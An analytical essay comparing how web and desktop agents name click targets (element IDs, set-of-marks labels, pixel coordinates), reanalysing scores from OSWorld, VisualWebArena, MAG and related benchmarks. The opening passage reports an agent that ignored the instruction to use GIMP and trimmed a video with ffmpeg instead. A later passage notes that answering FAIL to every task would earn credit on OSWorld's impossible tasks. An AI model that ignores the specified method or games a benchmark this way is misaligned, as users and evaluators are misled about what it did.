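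OSWorld's checkers don't penalise an agent for completing a task in an unexpected way. Xie and colleagues describe a task in which the agent was told to use GIMP to cut out the part of a video between seconds 2 and 4. The agent first tried to open a terminal by clicking at (70, 1350), which is 270 pixels below the bottom of a standard OSWorld desktop. It then opened the terminal with the keyboard shortcut and, without using GIMP, trimmed the video with ffmpeg, a command-line program for video and sound.

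Xie and colleagues present this task as easier for agents than for people, but they also say the agent ignored part of the instruction, and they don't report how the checker scored the run. GIMP is an image editor, and the benchmark's designers deliberately made 10 of its 26 GIMP tasks impossible to test whether agents notice. If this was one of them, the correct answer was FAIL, and a perfectly trimmed video would score zero. XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, has since acknowledged a related problem, which is that some instructions didn't make clear whether the agent had to use a particular application. For example, downloading an image is feasible, but downloading one in GIMP isn't.

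### Three actions under each scheme

The table shows the direct way to perform three kinds of action. The drag assumes that each spreadsheet cell is available as an element, and the map is a single element. The OSWorld positions for "Add to Cart" include 120 pixels for the browser tabs and address bar above the page.

| Action | WebArena, ID | WebArena, coordinates | VisualWebArena, mark | OSWorld, coordinates | OSWorld, mark |
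|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Add to Cart" | `click [1582]` | `click(640, 412)` | `click [33]` | `click(640, 532)` | `click(tag_7)` |
| Drag from cell C2 to C11 | No drag command | No drag command | No drag command | `moveTo(319, 247)`, `dragTo(319, 436)` | `moveTo(tag_12)`, `dragTo(tag_21)` |
| Left-click a street corner on a map | No name for the point | `click(x, y)` | No name for the point | `click(x, y)` | `click(x, y)`, without a mark |
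| Right-click the same corner | No right-click, no name | No right-click | No right-click, no name | `rightClick(x, y)` | `rightClick(x, y)`, without a mark |

The labelled button is within reach of every scheme, so agents differ only in how reliably they find it.

The cell positions come from one of Xie and colleagues' logs, in which the agent fills in a column of city names. It clicks at y = 268 for C3, 289 for C4 and 541 for C16, so the rows are 21 pixels apart, which puts C2 at 247 and C11 at 436. A coordinate agent that is 11 pixels too high or too low at either end of the drag selects the wrong range. The agent in the log missed a single cell this way when it clicked at y = 222 for C2, which at that spacing is the header row. Marks remove this kind of error, but the agent then has to pick two cells by number from what may be hundreds.

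A user can also select the range without dragging. Spreadsheet programs usually have a box that shows the address of the current cell, and the user can type `C2:C11` into it and press Enter. WebArena has no drag command, but if this box had the ID 210, the agent could write `type [210] [C2:C11] [1]`. The same method would work for a range of 2,000 rows, most of them off the screen.

A scheme can limit both where an agent clicks and which kind of click it makes. Suppose an agent must right-click a street corner on a map to open a menu with the entry "Directions from here". WebArena's coordinate option lets the agent specify the corner's position but not right-click there. An ID agent in BrowserGym can right-click the map, but only at its centre, so it can right-click the corner if it first searches for it and the map centres on it. A WebArena ID agent could left-click the corner in the same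 way, but it couldn't open the menu because it can't right-click.

An agent can complete some of WebArena's map tasks without clicking on the map itself. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the user wants to compare walking and driving times between two named places. The agent can type both names into the route form and read the times from the page.

No one seems to have published a count of the WebArena or VisualWebArena tasks that an agent can't complete with IDs or marks. Any task that such an agent has completed by its own actions is reachable, so the number of remaining tasks is an upper limit on that count. But a failed task may be out of reach or just too hard for the model. To tell which, researchers could ask people to do the tasks with only the agent's commands and see which ones they can't finish.

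## The benchmark authors' own comparisons

Koh and colleagues and Xie and colleagues tested several models with and without marks on the same tasks. Their results date from 2024, and the companies behind the models have since replaced those models. *macOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark for agents on Apple computers, describes set-of-marks labels as something that early agents relied on. The 2024 results show how much a model's score changed with the setting, but not how well a current agent would do.

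### Twelve more tasks with marks

VisualWebArena compares two multimodal agents, one that selects page elements by their accessibility-tree IDs and one that selects them by set-of-marks labels. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest model, scored 15.05% with the tree and 16.37% with marks. Google's Gemini-Pro scored lower with marks, falling from 6.04% to 5.71%.

| Agent | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | Overall |
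|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, tree | 8.12% | 12.38% | 19.74% | 15.05% |
| GPT-4V, SoM | 9.83% | 17.14% | 19.31% | 16.37% |
| Gemini-Pro, tree | 3.42% | 4.29% | 8.15% | 6.04% |
| Gemini-Pro, SoM | 3.42% | 3.81% | 7.73% | 5.71% |

In their text, Koh and colleagues accidentally swap GPT-4V's figures for Classifieds and Reddit. According to their table, the larger gain was on Reddit.

Overall, GPT-4V solved 149 of the 910 tasks with marks and 137 with the tree. The difference is 12 tasks: ten more on Reddit, four more on Classifieds and two fewer on Shopping. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

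√(0.1505 × 0.8495 / 910 + 0.1637 × 0.8363 / 910) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points, which is about 16 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly −2.0 to +4.7 points. So marks may have made GPT-4V slightly worse, or they may have helped it a good deal more than the table suggests. The gain on Reddit is 4.8 points, but with only about 210 tasks on that site its standard error is 3.5 points.

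This calculation ignores that both agents attempted the same tasks. A better test would count the tasks that only one of them solved. If the SoM agent alone solved 24 tasks and the tree agent alone solved 12, the difference would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the counts were 60 and 48, it would fall well short. Koh and colleagues don't report these counts. They also ran the GPT-4 models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their word choice partly random, so the same agent would probably solve a somewhat different set of tasks on a second attempt. The 910 tasks also come from only 314 templates. An agent that fails one task from a template will often fail the others too, so the results provide less independent evidence than 910 unrelated tasks would.

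Other changes to these agents affected their scores more than replacing the accessibility tree with marks did. When Koh and colleagues added captions to the text-only GPT-4 agent's tree, its score rose from 7.25% to 12.75%, a gain of 50 tasks, even though it still named targets by element ID. Gemini-Pro with the tree and screenshot solved 26 tasks with no worked examples in its prompt and 55 with three. Replacing the tree with marks lowered its total by three tasks.

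The choice of model also mattered. The SoM agent solved 180 tasks (19.78%) with GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4V. But Koh and colleagues ran GPT-4o only with marks, so we can't tell from this result whether marks helped it.

### Small pictures close together

Koh and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's gain from marks to Classifieds and Reddit having many small, closely packed images that often can't be distinguished in the accessibility tree. Marks made little difference to the other models. To explain this, they cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that only GPT-4V could use marks to pick out parts of an image.

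The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Classifieds is supposedly one of the two dense sites, yet agents completed only four more tasks there with marks. Grouping tasks by how crowded their pages are would have tested the explanation more directly than comparing whole sites, which also differ in what users do on them.

Marks ought to help with tasks that require the agent to find one exact image. The SoM agent with GPT-4V scored 18.9% on these tasks and 16.2% on the rest, while the other GPT-4 agents did relatively worse on them. But there are only about 79 such tasks, so the gap is roughly two tasks.

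Marks also didn't help with one task that seems well suited to them. The shopping page showed several tablecloths, and the agent was asked to add the red product in the second row to the cart. With GPT-4V, both the tree agent and the SoM agent clicked a blue tablecloth in the first row, then gave up when they couldn't find an option to order it in red. The SoM agent could have read the number next to the red one, so it probably misunderstood the picture or the request.

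Koh and colleagues also say that SoM generally does better on tasks with more navigation steps, because it simplifies what the agent sees and can do. In their example, the user asks the agent to find the newest advert for a white Google Pixel phone and comment with a bid $10 below the seller's price. The SoM agent narrowed its search to cell phones, found the listing and filled in the comment form. The tree agent never found the right search terms. But choosing search terms is part of planning, and both agents could type anything into the same search box. Perhaps the SoM agent planned better because it had less to work out at each step, but one run of each agent isn't enough to rule out luck.

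### Mixed results on the desktop

Xie and colleagues tested more combinations in OSWorld. Their agents that received a screenshot, either alone or with the accessibility tree, gave click positions as coordinates. Their set-of-marks agent mainly referred to elements by their labels.

| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | SoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
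| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |
| Gemini-Pro-1.5 | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 5.80% | 3.48% | 1.06% |

No setting was best for every model. The two OpenAI models did better with the accessibility tree than with set-of-marks labels, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini-Pro-1.5 did best with the labels. The older Gemini-Pro-Vision did best with screenshots alone.

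OSWorld has 369 tasks, so one task is worth about 0.27 percentage points. With marks, GPT-4V lost 0.40 points, or about one and a half tasks, which is no real difference. GPT-4o lost 6.6 points, or about 24 tasks. By the same rough calculation as before, that is more than three standard errors, so it is hard to attribute to chance. Claude 3 Opus gained eight or nine tasks and Gemini-Pro-1.5 about ten. Each gain is around one and a half standard errors, so it is suggestive at best.

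The clearest result in the table is that adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot more than doubled the scores of GPT-4V and GPT-4o, with clicks given as coordinates in both cases. GPT-4o did just as well without the screenshot, scoring 11.36% from the tree alone. With both inputs, it probably took most click positions from the tree, which fits Xie and colleagues' finding that misplaced clicks were common in the failures they examined. But the tree also lists the names and types of elements, so some of the gain may have come from understanding the screen better.

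One of their logs shows an agent using such positions to try to make a picture in GIMP less bright. The agent opens the "Colors" menu by clicking at `344 + 28, 64 + 12`, which is the menu's corner plus half its width and height. It then has to guess where "Brightness-Contrast" is in the list below, and assumes that the entries are 28 pixels apart. Its guesses instead open the dialogs for shadows and highlights, exposure, colour balance and colour temperature, and the task fails.

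The figures in the table come from the version of the paper dated 30 May 2024. In the NeurIPS 2024 version, Xie and colleagues repeat the lowest and highest overall scores, 0.99% and 12.24%. They also repeat that no baseline scored above 6.57% on tasks involving several applications, although GPT-4o scored 7.56% on those tasks with the tree alone in their May table. Perhaps they added GPT-4o's results after writing the text.

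In July 2025, Xie and colleagues released a larger revision, OSWorld-Verified, with repaired tasks and new baseline results. They ask anyone running OSWorld-Verified to compare with those results instead of earlier ones. OSWorld 2.0 followed in June 2026.

### Were the screens too crowded?

Xie and colleagues had expected set-of-marks labels to help GPT-4V, as they had in image understanding and on the web. They speculate that the boxes add enough noise to cancel out their benefit because desktop screens have a higher resolution and far more elements, such as spreadsheet cells.

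Their results for individual applications don't support the spreadsheet example. With the screenshot and tree, GPT-4V solved none of the 47 tasks in LibreOffice Calc. With marks it solved four, the best spreadsheet score of any baseline. It did worse elsewhere, for example dropping from five to three of the 23 tasks in the word processor LibreOffice Writer. These numbers are tiny, and a total loss of one and a half tasks hardly needs an explanation.

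GPT-4o's loss with set-of-marks labels needs explaining, and Xie and colleagues don't discuss it. Only two of the roughly 24 tasks it lost involved spreadsheets. It fell from seven tasks to one out of 23 in VS Code, from seven to two out of 46 in Chrome, and from ten to five out of 24 in the operating-system category. Crowding might explain the first two drops, since code editors and web pages can have a great many small elements. It is a less natural explanation for the operating-system tasks, which Xie and colleagues describe as oriented towards the command line, because an agent that types most of its work into a terminal needs few marks.

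GPT-4o was the best SoM agent in VisualWebArena, so it wasn't generally bad at using marks. Something seems to have gone wrong when it was combined with OSWorld's marked screens or prompt, but the published scores don't show what.

Xie and colleagues also mention that set-of-marks labelling sometimes has errors in professional software. An agent without marks can calculate and adjust its coordinates from the positions in the accessibility tree, for example by clicking 20 pixels further right. OSWorld's SoM list leaves out those positions, so an agent using it must rely on the box or estimate from the screenshot. This could hurt a model that is good at arithmetic but poor at pointing, as GPT-4o roughly appears to be in the table.

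### Smaller screenshots and moved windows

Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4V to test how image size affects performance in the screenshot and SoM settings. They shrank the screenshots to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their original width and height, and tested the agent on about 37 tasks, a tenth of the total. With screenshots alone, the agent did better at higher resolutions. With marks, it improved when the image shrank to 768 by 432 pixels, then became noticeably worse at the smallest size.

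The first result has two possible causes. A smaller image is harder to read, and the agent also had to give coordinates for the full-size screen, so at 40% scale it had to multiply every position by 2.5. Xie and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a reason for the lower scores. An SoM agent doesn't have to make this conversion.

The improvement with marks could well be noise. At GPT-4V's overall SoM score, we would expect four or five successes in 37 tasks, and a single extra success raises the score by 2.7 points. The improvement is also not good evidence for the crowding explanation, because shrinking the image leaves the same number of boxes on the screen and makes their labels harder to read.

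For the second test, Xie and colleagues chose 28 tasks on which their agents had a relatively high success rate of 50.79%. Before each task they moved the application's window, shrank it to its minimum size, or opened irrelevant programs and maximised them to cover the screen. Performance fell by 60% to 80%, which would leave a success rate of about 10% to 20%. The agents could sometimes switch to the right window but failed to maximise it, and got stuck on other things.

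Part of this drop would have happened anyway, because when researchers select tasks an agent did well on, they also select some on which it was lucky, and the luck won't repeat. Rerunning the same 28 tasks with the windows undisturbed would have measured this effect, but Xie and colleagues report no such run. Still, a fall of 60% or more seems too large for luck alone to explain.

OSWorld ran the window test only with marks, so the test doesn't show whether coordinate agents cope better. Moving a window shouldn't make the marks wrong, since the harness draws new ones for every observation. It would do more harm to an agent that had fallen back on remembered or guessed coordinates, or one that didn't know how to bring a hidden window to the front. Not knowing how to do that would be a problem under any grounding scheme.

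### Three changes in one comparison

In both benchmarks, the switch from tree to marks changed the image and the text as well as the grounding scheme.

| Comparison | Image | Text | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GPT-4: tree, then tree with captions | None | Gains captions | Element ID in both | 7.25% to 12.75% |
| VisualWebArena, GPT-4V: tree and screenshot, then SoM | Gains boxes and numbers | List of elements replaces tree | Element ID, then mark | 15.05% to 16.37% |
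| OSWorld, GPT-4V: screenshot, then screenshot and tree | Unchanged | Gains table with positions | Coordinates in both | 5.26% to 12.17% |
| OSWorld, GPT-4V: screenshot and tree, then SoM | Gains boxes and numbers | Loses positions and sizes, gains numbers | Coordinates, then mostly marks | 12.17% to 11.77% |
| OSWorld, GPT-4V: screenshot, then SoM | Gains boxes and numbers | Gains list of elements | Coordinates, then mostly marks | 5.26% to 11.77% |

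The extra text in the tree could account for the whole gain in the last row, because the coordinate agent improved by slightly more when it received the tree. Comparing only those two settings therefore doesn't show that marks are twice as good as coordinates.

A small difference is just as ambiguous, because the changes may have had no effect or their effects may have cancelled out. For example, GPT-4V's OSWorld scores would look almost as they do now if choosing a mark instead of calculating coordinates added three points, while the clutter of boxes and the missing positions subtracted three.

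A cleaner test would give the model the same marked screenshot and the same list of mark numbers and positions in two runs, and have it answer with a mark in one run and coordinates in the other. *MAG*, for instance, has since compared marks and coordinates on one set of web tasks.

Changing the text can also change where it gets cut off. Koh and colleagues cut off most models' text observations after 3,840 tokens (word fragments). The tree and the SoM list differ in length, so on a long page they may stop at different elements. An agent that relies on the tree loses the IDs of everything after the cut, while an SoM agent can still read those marks on the screenshot. In OSWorld, about 90% of the tables fit into 6,000 tokens each, but the prompt contains the three most recent observations. If the total is too long for the model, Xie and colleagues drop the oldest text.

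The prompt also affects success rates. When Xie and colleagues first tried the screenshot setting, they used worked examples in the style of VisualWebArena and got a success rate of 2.79%. They then switched to a chat format that included recent observations and actions, and GPT-4V reached 5.26%, still using only screenshots and coordinates.

Some of the score differences in OSWorld may have little to do with clicking. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by answering FAIL. An agent that gave this answer to every task would score 8.13%, which is higher than any screenshot-only score in the table and any SoM score except GPT-4V's.

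Xie and colleagues noticed that Gemini-Pro gave up easily in the screenshot setting, which earned it credit for some impossible tasks. This may be why Gemini-Pro-Vision appears to do best with screenshots alone. Its score fell by the equivalent of about nine tasks when it also received the accessibility tree, and six of those were in GIMP, which has the most impossible tasks.

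## Experiments that change the scheme and keep the tasks

The 2024 baselines changed the image, the text and how the agent names its target all at once. *MAG*, a 2026 benchmark built on WebArena's sites, changes only how the agent names its target.

At each step the agent receives a 1440 by 900 screenshot with numbered boxes and a text list of up to 130 elements, giving each element's number, type and visible text. It can click, type, choose from a dropdown, scroll, press Enter, go back or finish, and it has 25 steps per task. At every step it must also write a sentence telling a human user what to do, because the benchmark is partly about producing such guides. These sentences are the agent's only record of earlier steps.

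The model must give the target's number under the SoM prompt and a pair of coordinates under the coordinate prompt. The coordinate prompt also includes an instruction to use the menu to locate the element and then act on its position on the screen. The wording is otherwise the same.

### Marks against coordinates on 174 tasks

The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 174. The last two columns count tasks that a model solved under one scheme but not the other.

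| Model | Marks | Coordinates | Only with marks | Only with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62 (35.6%) | 65 (37.4%) | 11 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 (34.5%) | 36 (20.7%) | 34 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 (27.6%) | 47 (27.0%) | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, untrained | 14 (8.0%) | 3 (1.7%) | not given | not given |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained on demonstrations | 12 (6.9%) | 13 (7.5%) | not given | not given |
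| Qwen3.5 9B, 5 rounds of reinforcement learning | 19 (10.9%) | 16 (9.2%) | not given | not given |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 10 rounds | 23 (13.2%) | 14 (8.0%) | 15 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude each did about equally well with marks and with coordinates. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's difference runs from 4.0 points in favour of marks to 7.5 in favour of coordinates, and Claude's is similar. These results don't rule out a real difference of four or five points.

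If coordinate clicks were slightly less reliable than marks, their disadvantage should grow with task length. GPT-5.5's results weakly fit this prediction. It completed five more tasks with coordinates than with marks among the 71 shortest tasks, and one fewer among the 37 longest. Chance in a handful of runs could produce that pattern.

Gemini is the exception, solving 24 more tasks with marks than with coordinates. The confidence interval for the difference, 6.9 to 21.3 points, excludes zero. Malformed answers don't explain the gap, since 96.4% of its coordinate steps were valid, compared with 94.9% of its steps with marks.

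The units might explain some of it. In *ComponentBench*, a study of small interface tasks, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that the Gemini models they tested give coordinates on a grid from 0 to 1000, which their harness converts to pixels. *MAG* specifies pixels and describes no conversion for particular models. If Gemini 3.5 Flash answered on the grid anyway, it would give (444, 458) for a button centred at (640, 412), and the click would land almost 200 pixels too far left. In the *ComponentBench* tests, with the conversion in place, the older Gemini 3 Flash scored only 1.7 points lower with coordinates than with marks.

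The unit error is a guess. Gemini solved 36 of the *MAG* tasks with coordinates, so it can't have missed every time, and it may have followed the instruction to use pixels. Anyone with the logs could check, because a unit error would stretch or shrink all the click positions by the same proportions. Until someone checks, I would not read the 13.8 points as a measure of how well Gemini can point.

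The small model's result is also less certain than it looks. The headline success rates are 13.2% with marks (23 of 174 tasks) and 9.2% with coordinates (16 tasks), but they compare the tenth round of training with marks to the fifth round with coordinates, which was the better of the two coordinate results. After ten rounds of each, the model solved 23 tasks with marks and 14 with coordinates. It solved 15 tasks only with marks and 6 only with coordinates, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Each scheme also had only one training run, and 159 of the 174 test tasks share a template with a training task. The version with marks solved one of the other 15.

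### What the coordinate agent still sees

The coordinate agent in *MAG* receives a screenshot with the same numbered boxes as the SoM agent's. The boxes show where each element begins and ends, which could make aiming easier, but they could also make it harder. The results therefore don't measure how these models would perform on an unmarked screenshot like the one OSWorld's screenshot-only agent receives.

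The coordinate agent may also be unable to use its main advantage, clicking things that have no mark. The SoM prompt tells the model never to target an element that isn't on the menu, and the coordinate prompt seems to contain the same ban, since it reportedly shares every rule except the two changes above. A model that obeyed the ban would use coordinates only to click things it could have named by number.

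The choice of tasks, by contrast, favors coordinates. The tasks come from successful runs by OpAgent, another web agent, which completed 581 of WebArena's 812 tasks with its actions recorded as coordinates. A coordinate agent has therefore already completed every task in the set, and any task that only an agent with marks could complete would be missing. The selection also makes the tasks easier than WebArena as a whole, so the success rates can't be compared with those on the full benchmark.

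### A fifth of the targets had no mark

To produce demonstrations for both schemes, the researchers replayed OpAgent's runs and looked up which mark each recorded position fell on. When a position fell on no mark, they kept the step only in the coordinate version, which has 5,779 steps. The SoM version has 4,760.

Missing marks account for the whole difference of 1,019 steps, or 21.4% of the 4,768 steps that need a target. The affected steps were 820 clicks, 185 typing steps and 14 dropdown choices. Of these, 378 were on GitLab and 354 on the shop's administration panel, but only seven were on the map site, probably because OpAgent mostly used the site's search box and route form.

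An agent with marks may be stuck less than 21.4% of the time, because some of the missing targets were "Post" and "Submit" buttons, and an agent can sometimes submit a form by pressing Enter instead. The demonstrations never use Enter, but GPT-5.5 pressed it in 2.5% of its steps with marks. It also solved almost as many tasks with marks as with coordinates, so the missing targets can't have hurt its overall results much.

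The conversion also mislabeled some clicks. When a menu opens on top of the page, the recorded position can match an element underneath the menu. An automatic check flagged 3.9% of the SoM click targets as suspect, mostly in such menus. Neither problem affects the success rates directly, because the checkers test the live site, not the demonstrations. Both matter for the 9B model, which was trained on 3,308 steps with marks and 4,018 with coordinates. The version with marks scored higher despite training on sequences with missing steps.

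### 2,910 short tasks in one harness

Guan and colleagues tested much smaller tasks, such as picking a date, moving a slider, or filtering the middle one of three similar tables. The tasks cover 97 kinds of interface component, with 30 tasks for each. A person needs 2.7 steps on average, and the agents can take up to 20. Language models wrote the task descriptions and built the pages, and a person then completed every task twice to check that it worked.

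Three of the settings run in the same harness, which is based on BrowserGym:

- With the accessibility tree, the agent gets a screenshot and the tree as text, and names targets by element ID.
- With SoM, it gets a screenshot with numbered boxes and also answers with a number.
- In the pixel setting, it gets only the plain screenshot and answers with coordinates.

The SoM agent apparently gets no text list, unlike the SoM agents in VisualWebArena and OSWorld. It has to read everything off the picture.

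| Model | Accessibility tree | SoM | Pixel | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |

A seventh model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ran only in its own pixel harness and scored 12.6%.

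GPT-5 mini scored 34.2 points lower with pixels than with the tree, a difference of almost a thousand tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 points higher. With this many tasks, the 95% intervals extend at most 1.9 points either side of each score. GPT-5.4 scored 6.8 points higher with pixels than with SoM, with an interval of 5.3 to 8.3.

GPT-5 mini lost the text and also had to give coordinates, so coordinates alone don't explain all of its loss. The SoM column helps separate the two effects. Moving from the tree to SoM removes the text and adds boxes, but the agent still answers with a number. Five of the six models, including GPT-5 mini, lost between 2.5 and 4.6 points at this step. Most of GPT-5 mini's loss, 29.6 points, came at the next step, when the boxes were removed and it had to give coordinates.

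Qwen3-VL-235B shows the opposite pattern, losing 22.6 points when the text was removed and only 3.9 more when it had to point. Its total loss of 26.5 points is similar to GPT-5 mini's but seems to have a different cause, which the first and last columns alone don't show.

The gap can also change quickly from one model to the next. GPT-5 mini's gap had mostly disappeared in GPT-5.4 mini, a later small model from the same company, which scored only 2.0 points lower with pixels than with the tree.

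### Extra steps and repeated runs

GPT-5.4's small lead with pixels over the tree depends on the step limit. In no more steps than the human reference, it solved 48.1% of the tasks with pixels and 56.5% with the tree. With up to three times as many steps as the human, the two were nearly level, at 75.7% and 76.3%. The pixel agent moved ahead only when it could take even more steps, presumably because it had time to notice a miss and try again.

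Guan and colleagues also ran four of the models a second time on 278 tasks, in the pixel and Browser-Use settings. Overall scores changed by at most 1.4 points, but results on individual tasks were much less stable. In the pixel setting, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% both times, even though 17.3% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. For the other three models, 9% to 14% of the tasks switched in that setting.

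This helps interpret *MAG*, where GPT-5.5 had different outcomes under the two schemes on 25 of 174 tasks, or 14%. Running the same scheme twice might have produced nearly as many differences, so those 25 tasks may not show that an agent would do better by choosing between marks and coordinates for each task. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks have very different tasks.

### Clutter, sliders and dragging

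Crowded pages hurt the pixel agents most. On average across the models, medium clutter lowered the pixel score by 14.3 points and the tree score by 0.2, while compact spacing lowered them by 13.6 and 4.5. GPT-5.4 did better with pixels on pages without clutter (86.1% against 81.6%) but better with the tree on pages with medium clutter (82.3% against 72.6%).

Clutter seems a reasonable explanation. The cluttered pages belong to different tasks, which might be harder for other reasons, but then the tree agents should have done worse on them too, and they hardly did. The result also gives some support to Koh and colleagues' suspicion about small pictures packed closely together, though they compared marks with a text tree rather than coordinates.

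Sliders are hard under every scheme. The component family that includes sliders and colour pickers had an average pass rate of 53.8% with the tree, 53.9% with SoM and 56.2% with pixels. An agent can't use an element's number to specify where along the slider to put the handle. Range sliders, which have two handles, had a pass rate of 39.9% across all models and settings, although a person needs only about two steps to set one.

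In one of the logs, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a load meter to 42% using coordinates. The bar was about 100 pixels long, so each pixel was worth about one percentage point. The model found the right bar at once and moved it from 15% to 28%, but its drags kept overshooting or falling short, and it ran out of steps.

Dragging gives a stranger result:

| Type of task | Accessibility tree | SoM | Pixel | Browser-Use |
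|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag and drop | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 29.7% |
| Sliders and other precise controls | 53.8% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 74.0% |
| Text and code editors | 67.8% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 83.6% |
| Buttons, links and menus | 96.1% | 89.9% | 83.1% | 97.3% |

The tree and SoM agents both name the things they drag by number, but their scores are 40 points apart, so the use of numbers can't explain the difference. Some draggable cards and column borders may have had no box, or the tree's text may have made rows easier to tell apart. Guan and colleagues don't separate these explanations, but they say that results for window splitters, the thin bars between panels, depend on whether the agent's observation includes the bar as a control.

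### Why Browser-Use is a separate case

Every model that ran in Browser-Use, a separate open-source framework for web agents, got its best score there. Browser-Use gives the agent a screenshot, DOM information and element references. It also allows up to four actions per turn, so an agent with a limit of 20 turns can take up to 80 actions, four times as many as in the other settings.

GPT-5 mini scores 87.0% with Browser-Use and 48.9% with pixels, but the Browser-Use setup also has a different framework, more information, a different action set and a larger budget. We therefore can't say how much of its lead comes from the way it names targets. Guan and colleagues reasonably treat it as a reference point for what a well-equipped agent can do. It has no lead on drag and drop, as that row shows, because its DOM-based actions can't reproduce a real drag on, say, a board of task cards.

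### How far scores move when the scheme stays the same

Changing the observation alone can move scores as much as most of the differences above. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 330 office tasks from the WorkArena benchmark. The agents always named targets by element ID, but they read either the accessibility tree or the page's much longer HTML, which also included layout information.

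GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort scored 55.8% with the tree and 73.3% with HTML. The same switch lowered the score of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, from 46.4% to 27.6%. Adding a screenshot to the tree changed scores less, by −0.2 to +6.7 points depending on the model.

The way nesting was written also affected scores. The tree used indentation to show which elements were inside others, while the HTML used tags. When the researchers used tags for the tree too, GPT-5.1's score rose to 60.0%, so about four points of the 17.5-point gap came from the format. gpt-oss-20b scored 27.6% when given HTML with tags and 14.8% when given HTML with indentation.

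The logged errors may explain why longer text helps one model and hurts another. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b gave IDs that didn't exist much more often. GPT-5.1 didn't have this problem, and it clicked on covered elements less often. Enomoto and colleagues think the stronger models avoided blocked clicks by using the HTML's information about which elements lie on top of others. They didn't test this by removing that information, and they leave open whether any of their findings would hold for agents that use coordinates.

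Two studies from 2024 support a similar point, using models that are now old. In *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance*, Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue (2024) shuffled the list of elements in about 54 easy VisualWebArena tasks that the original SoM agent had solved. The marks in the screenshot changed to match, and the agent still wrote commands like `click [33]`. Gemini 1.5's success rate fell from 64.0% to 37.0%. GPT-4V's fell from 74.1% to either 44.4% or 37.0%, because two tables in the paper disagree.

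The normal order follows the structure of the page, so a price comes near its product and a label near its field. Shuffling removes those clues. The drop is probably larger than it would be on the whole benchmark, because GPT-4V had already solved these tasks with the normal order, which left little room for improvement. Removing the text list completely was even worse for Gemini, which solved 3.7% of the tasks from the marked screenshot alone, while GPT-4V solved 38.9%.

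*Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao et al., 2024) compared sources of marks on 154 Windows tasks, about two thirds of them adapted from OSWorld. Some agents got marks only from programs that detect text and icons in the screenshot. Others also got marks from Windows' accessibility tree. GPT-4V's success rate with the detector OmniParser rose from 12.5% to 19.5% when the tree's marks were added, but GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.6%.

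Bonatti and colleagues conclude that precise marks are crucial. GPT-4V's gain is about 11 tasks, which is a little under two standard errors, so it isn't convincing by itself. But they tried four models with three detectors, and the extra marks helped in 10 of the 12 cases, which is better evidence that the source of the marks matters, even if the size of the effect is uncertain. Getting the extra marks requires reading the tree, which can take from a few seconds to several minutes on a complicated screen.

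### Why there is no conversion rate

The table shows what changes in each comparison and how far scores moved, in percentage points. The *MAG* row leaves out the 9B model.

| Comparison | Image | Text | Target | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MAG*, marks to coordinates | Same, with marks | Same | Mark, then coordinates | −13.8 to +1.7 |
| Guan and colleagues, tree to SoM | Gains marks | Loses the tree | Number in both | −22.6 to −2.5 |
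| Guan and colleagues, SoM to pixel | Loses marks | None in either | Mark, then coordinates | −29.6 to +6.8 |
| Enomoto and colleagues, tree to HTML | None | Much longer | Element ID in both | −18.8 to +17.5 |
| Chi and colleagues, normal to random order | Marks renumbered | Same lines, shuffled | Mark in both | −37.0 to −7.4 |
| Bonatti and colleagues, adding the tree's marks | More marks | More elements | Mostly marks | −4.6 to +7.0 |

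*MAG* answers well the narrow question of whether it matters if a model that sees marks and a menu replies with a number or a position. The tests by Guan and colleagues are closer to the choice a developer faces, since developers usually build pixel agents to avoid needing the tree or the marks. But these tests measure the combined effect of changing what the model sees and how it replies.

Neither study lets us convert a score from one scheme to another. Suppose an agent scores 40% on WebArena with element IDs and we want to estimate its score with coordinates. GPT-5 mini's pixel score is 0.59 times its tree score, which would give about 24%, while GPT-5.4's ratio of 1.03 would give about 41%. We have no reason to choose one ratio over the other for a model that appears in neither study.

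The ratio would also depend on the tasks. Averaged over the models, the tree's lead over pixels was under 5 points on the easiest tasks that Guan and colleagues used and 21.9 points on the hardest. A small difference per interaction can also grow over a long task. If a task consisted of five independent interactions, each as hard as the average one in that study, GPT-5 mini would finish 40% of such tasks with the tree and 3% with pixels. Real tasks differ because many of their steps are easy clicks and agents can recover from mistakes, but a ratio from three-step tasks still wouldn't carry over to thirty-step ones.

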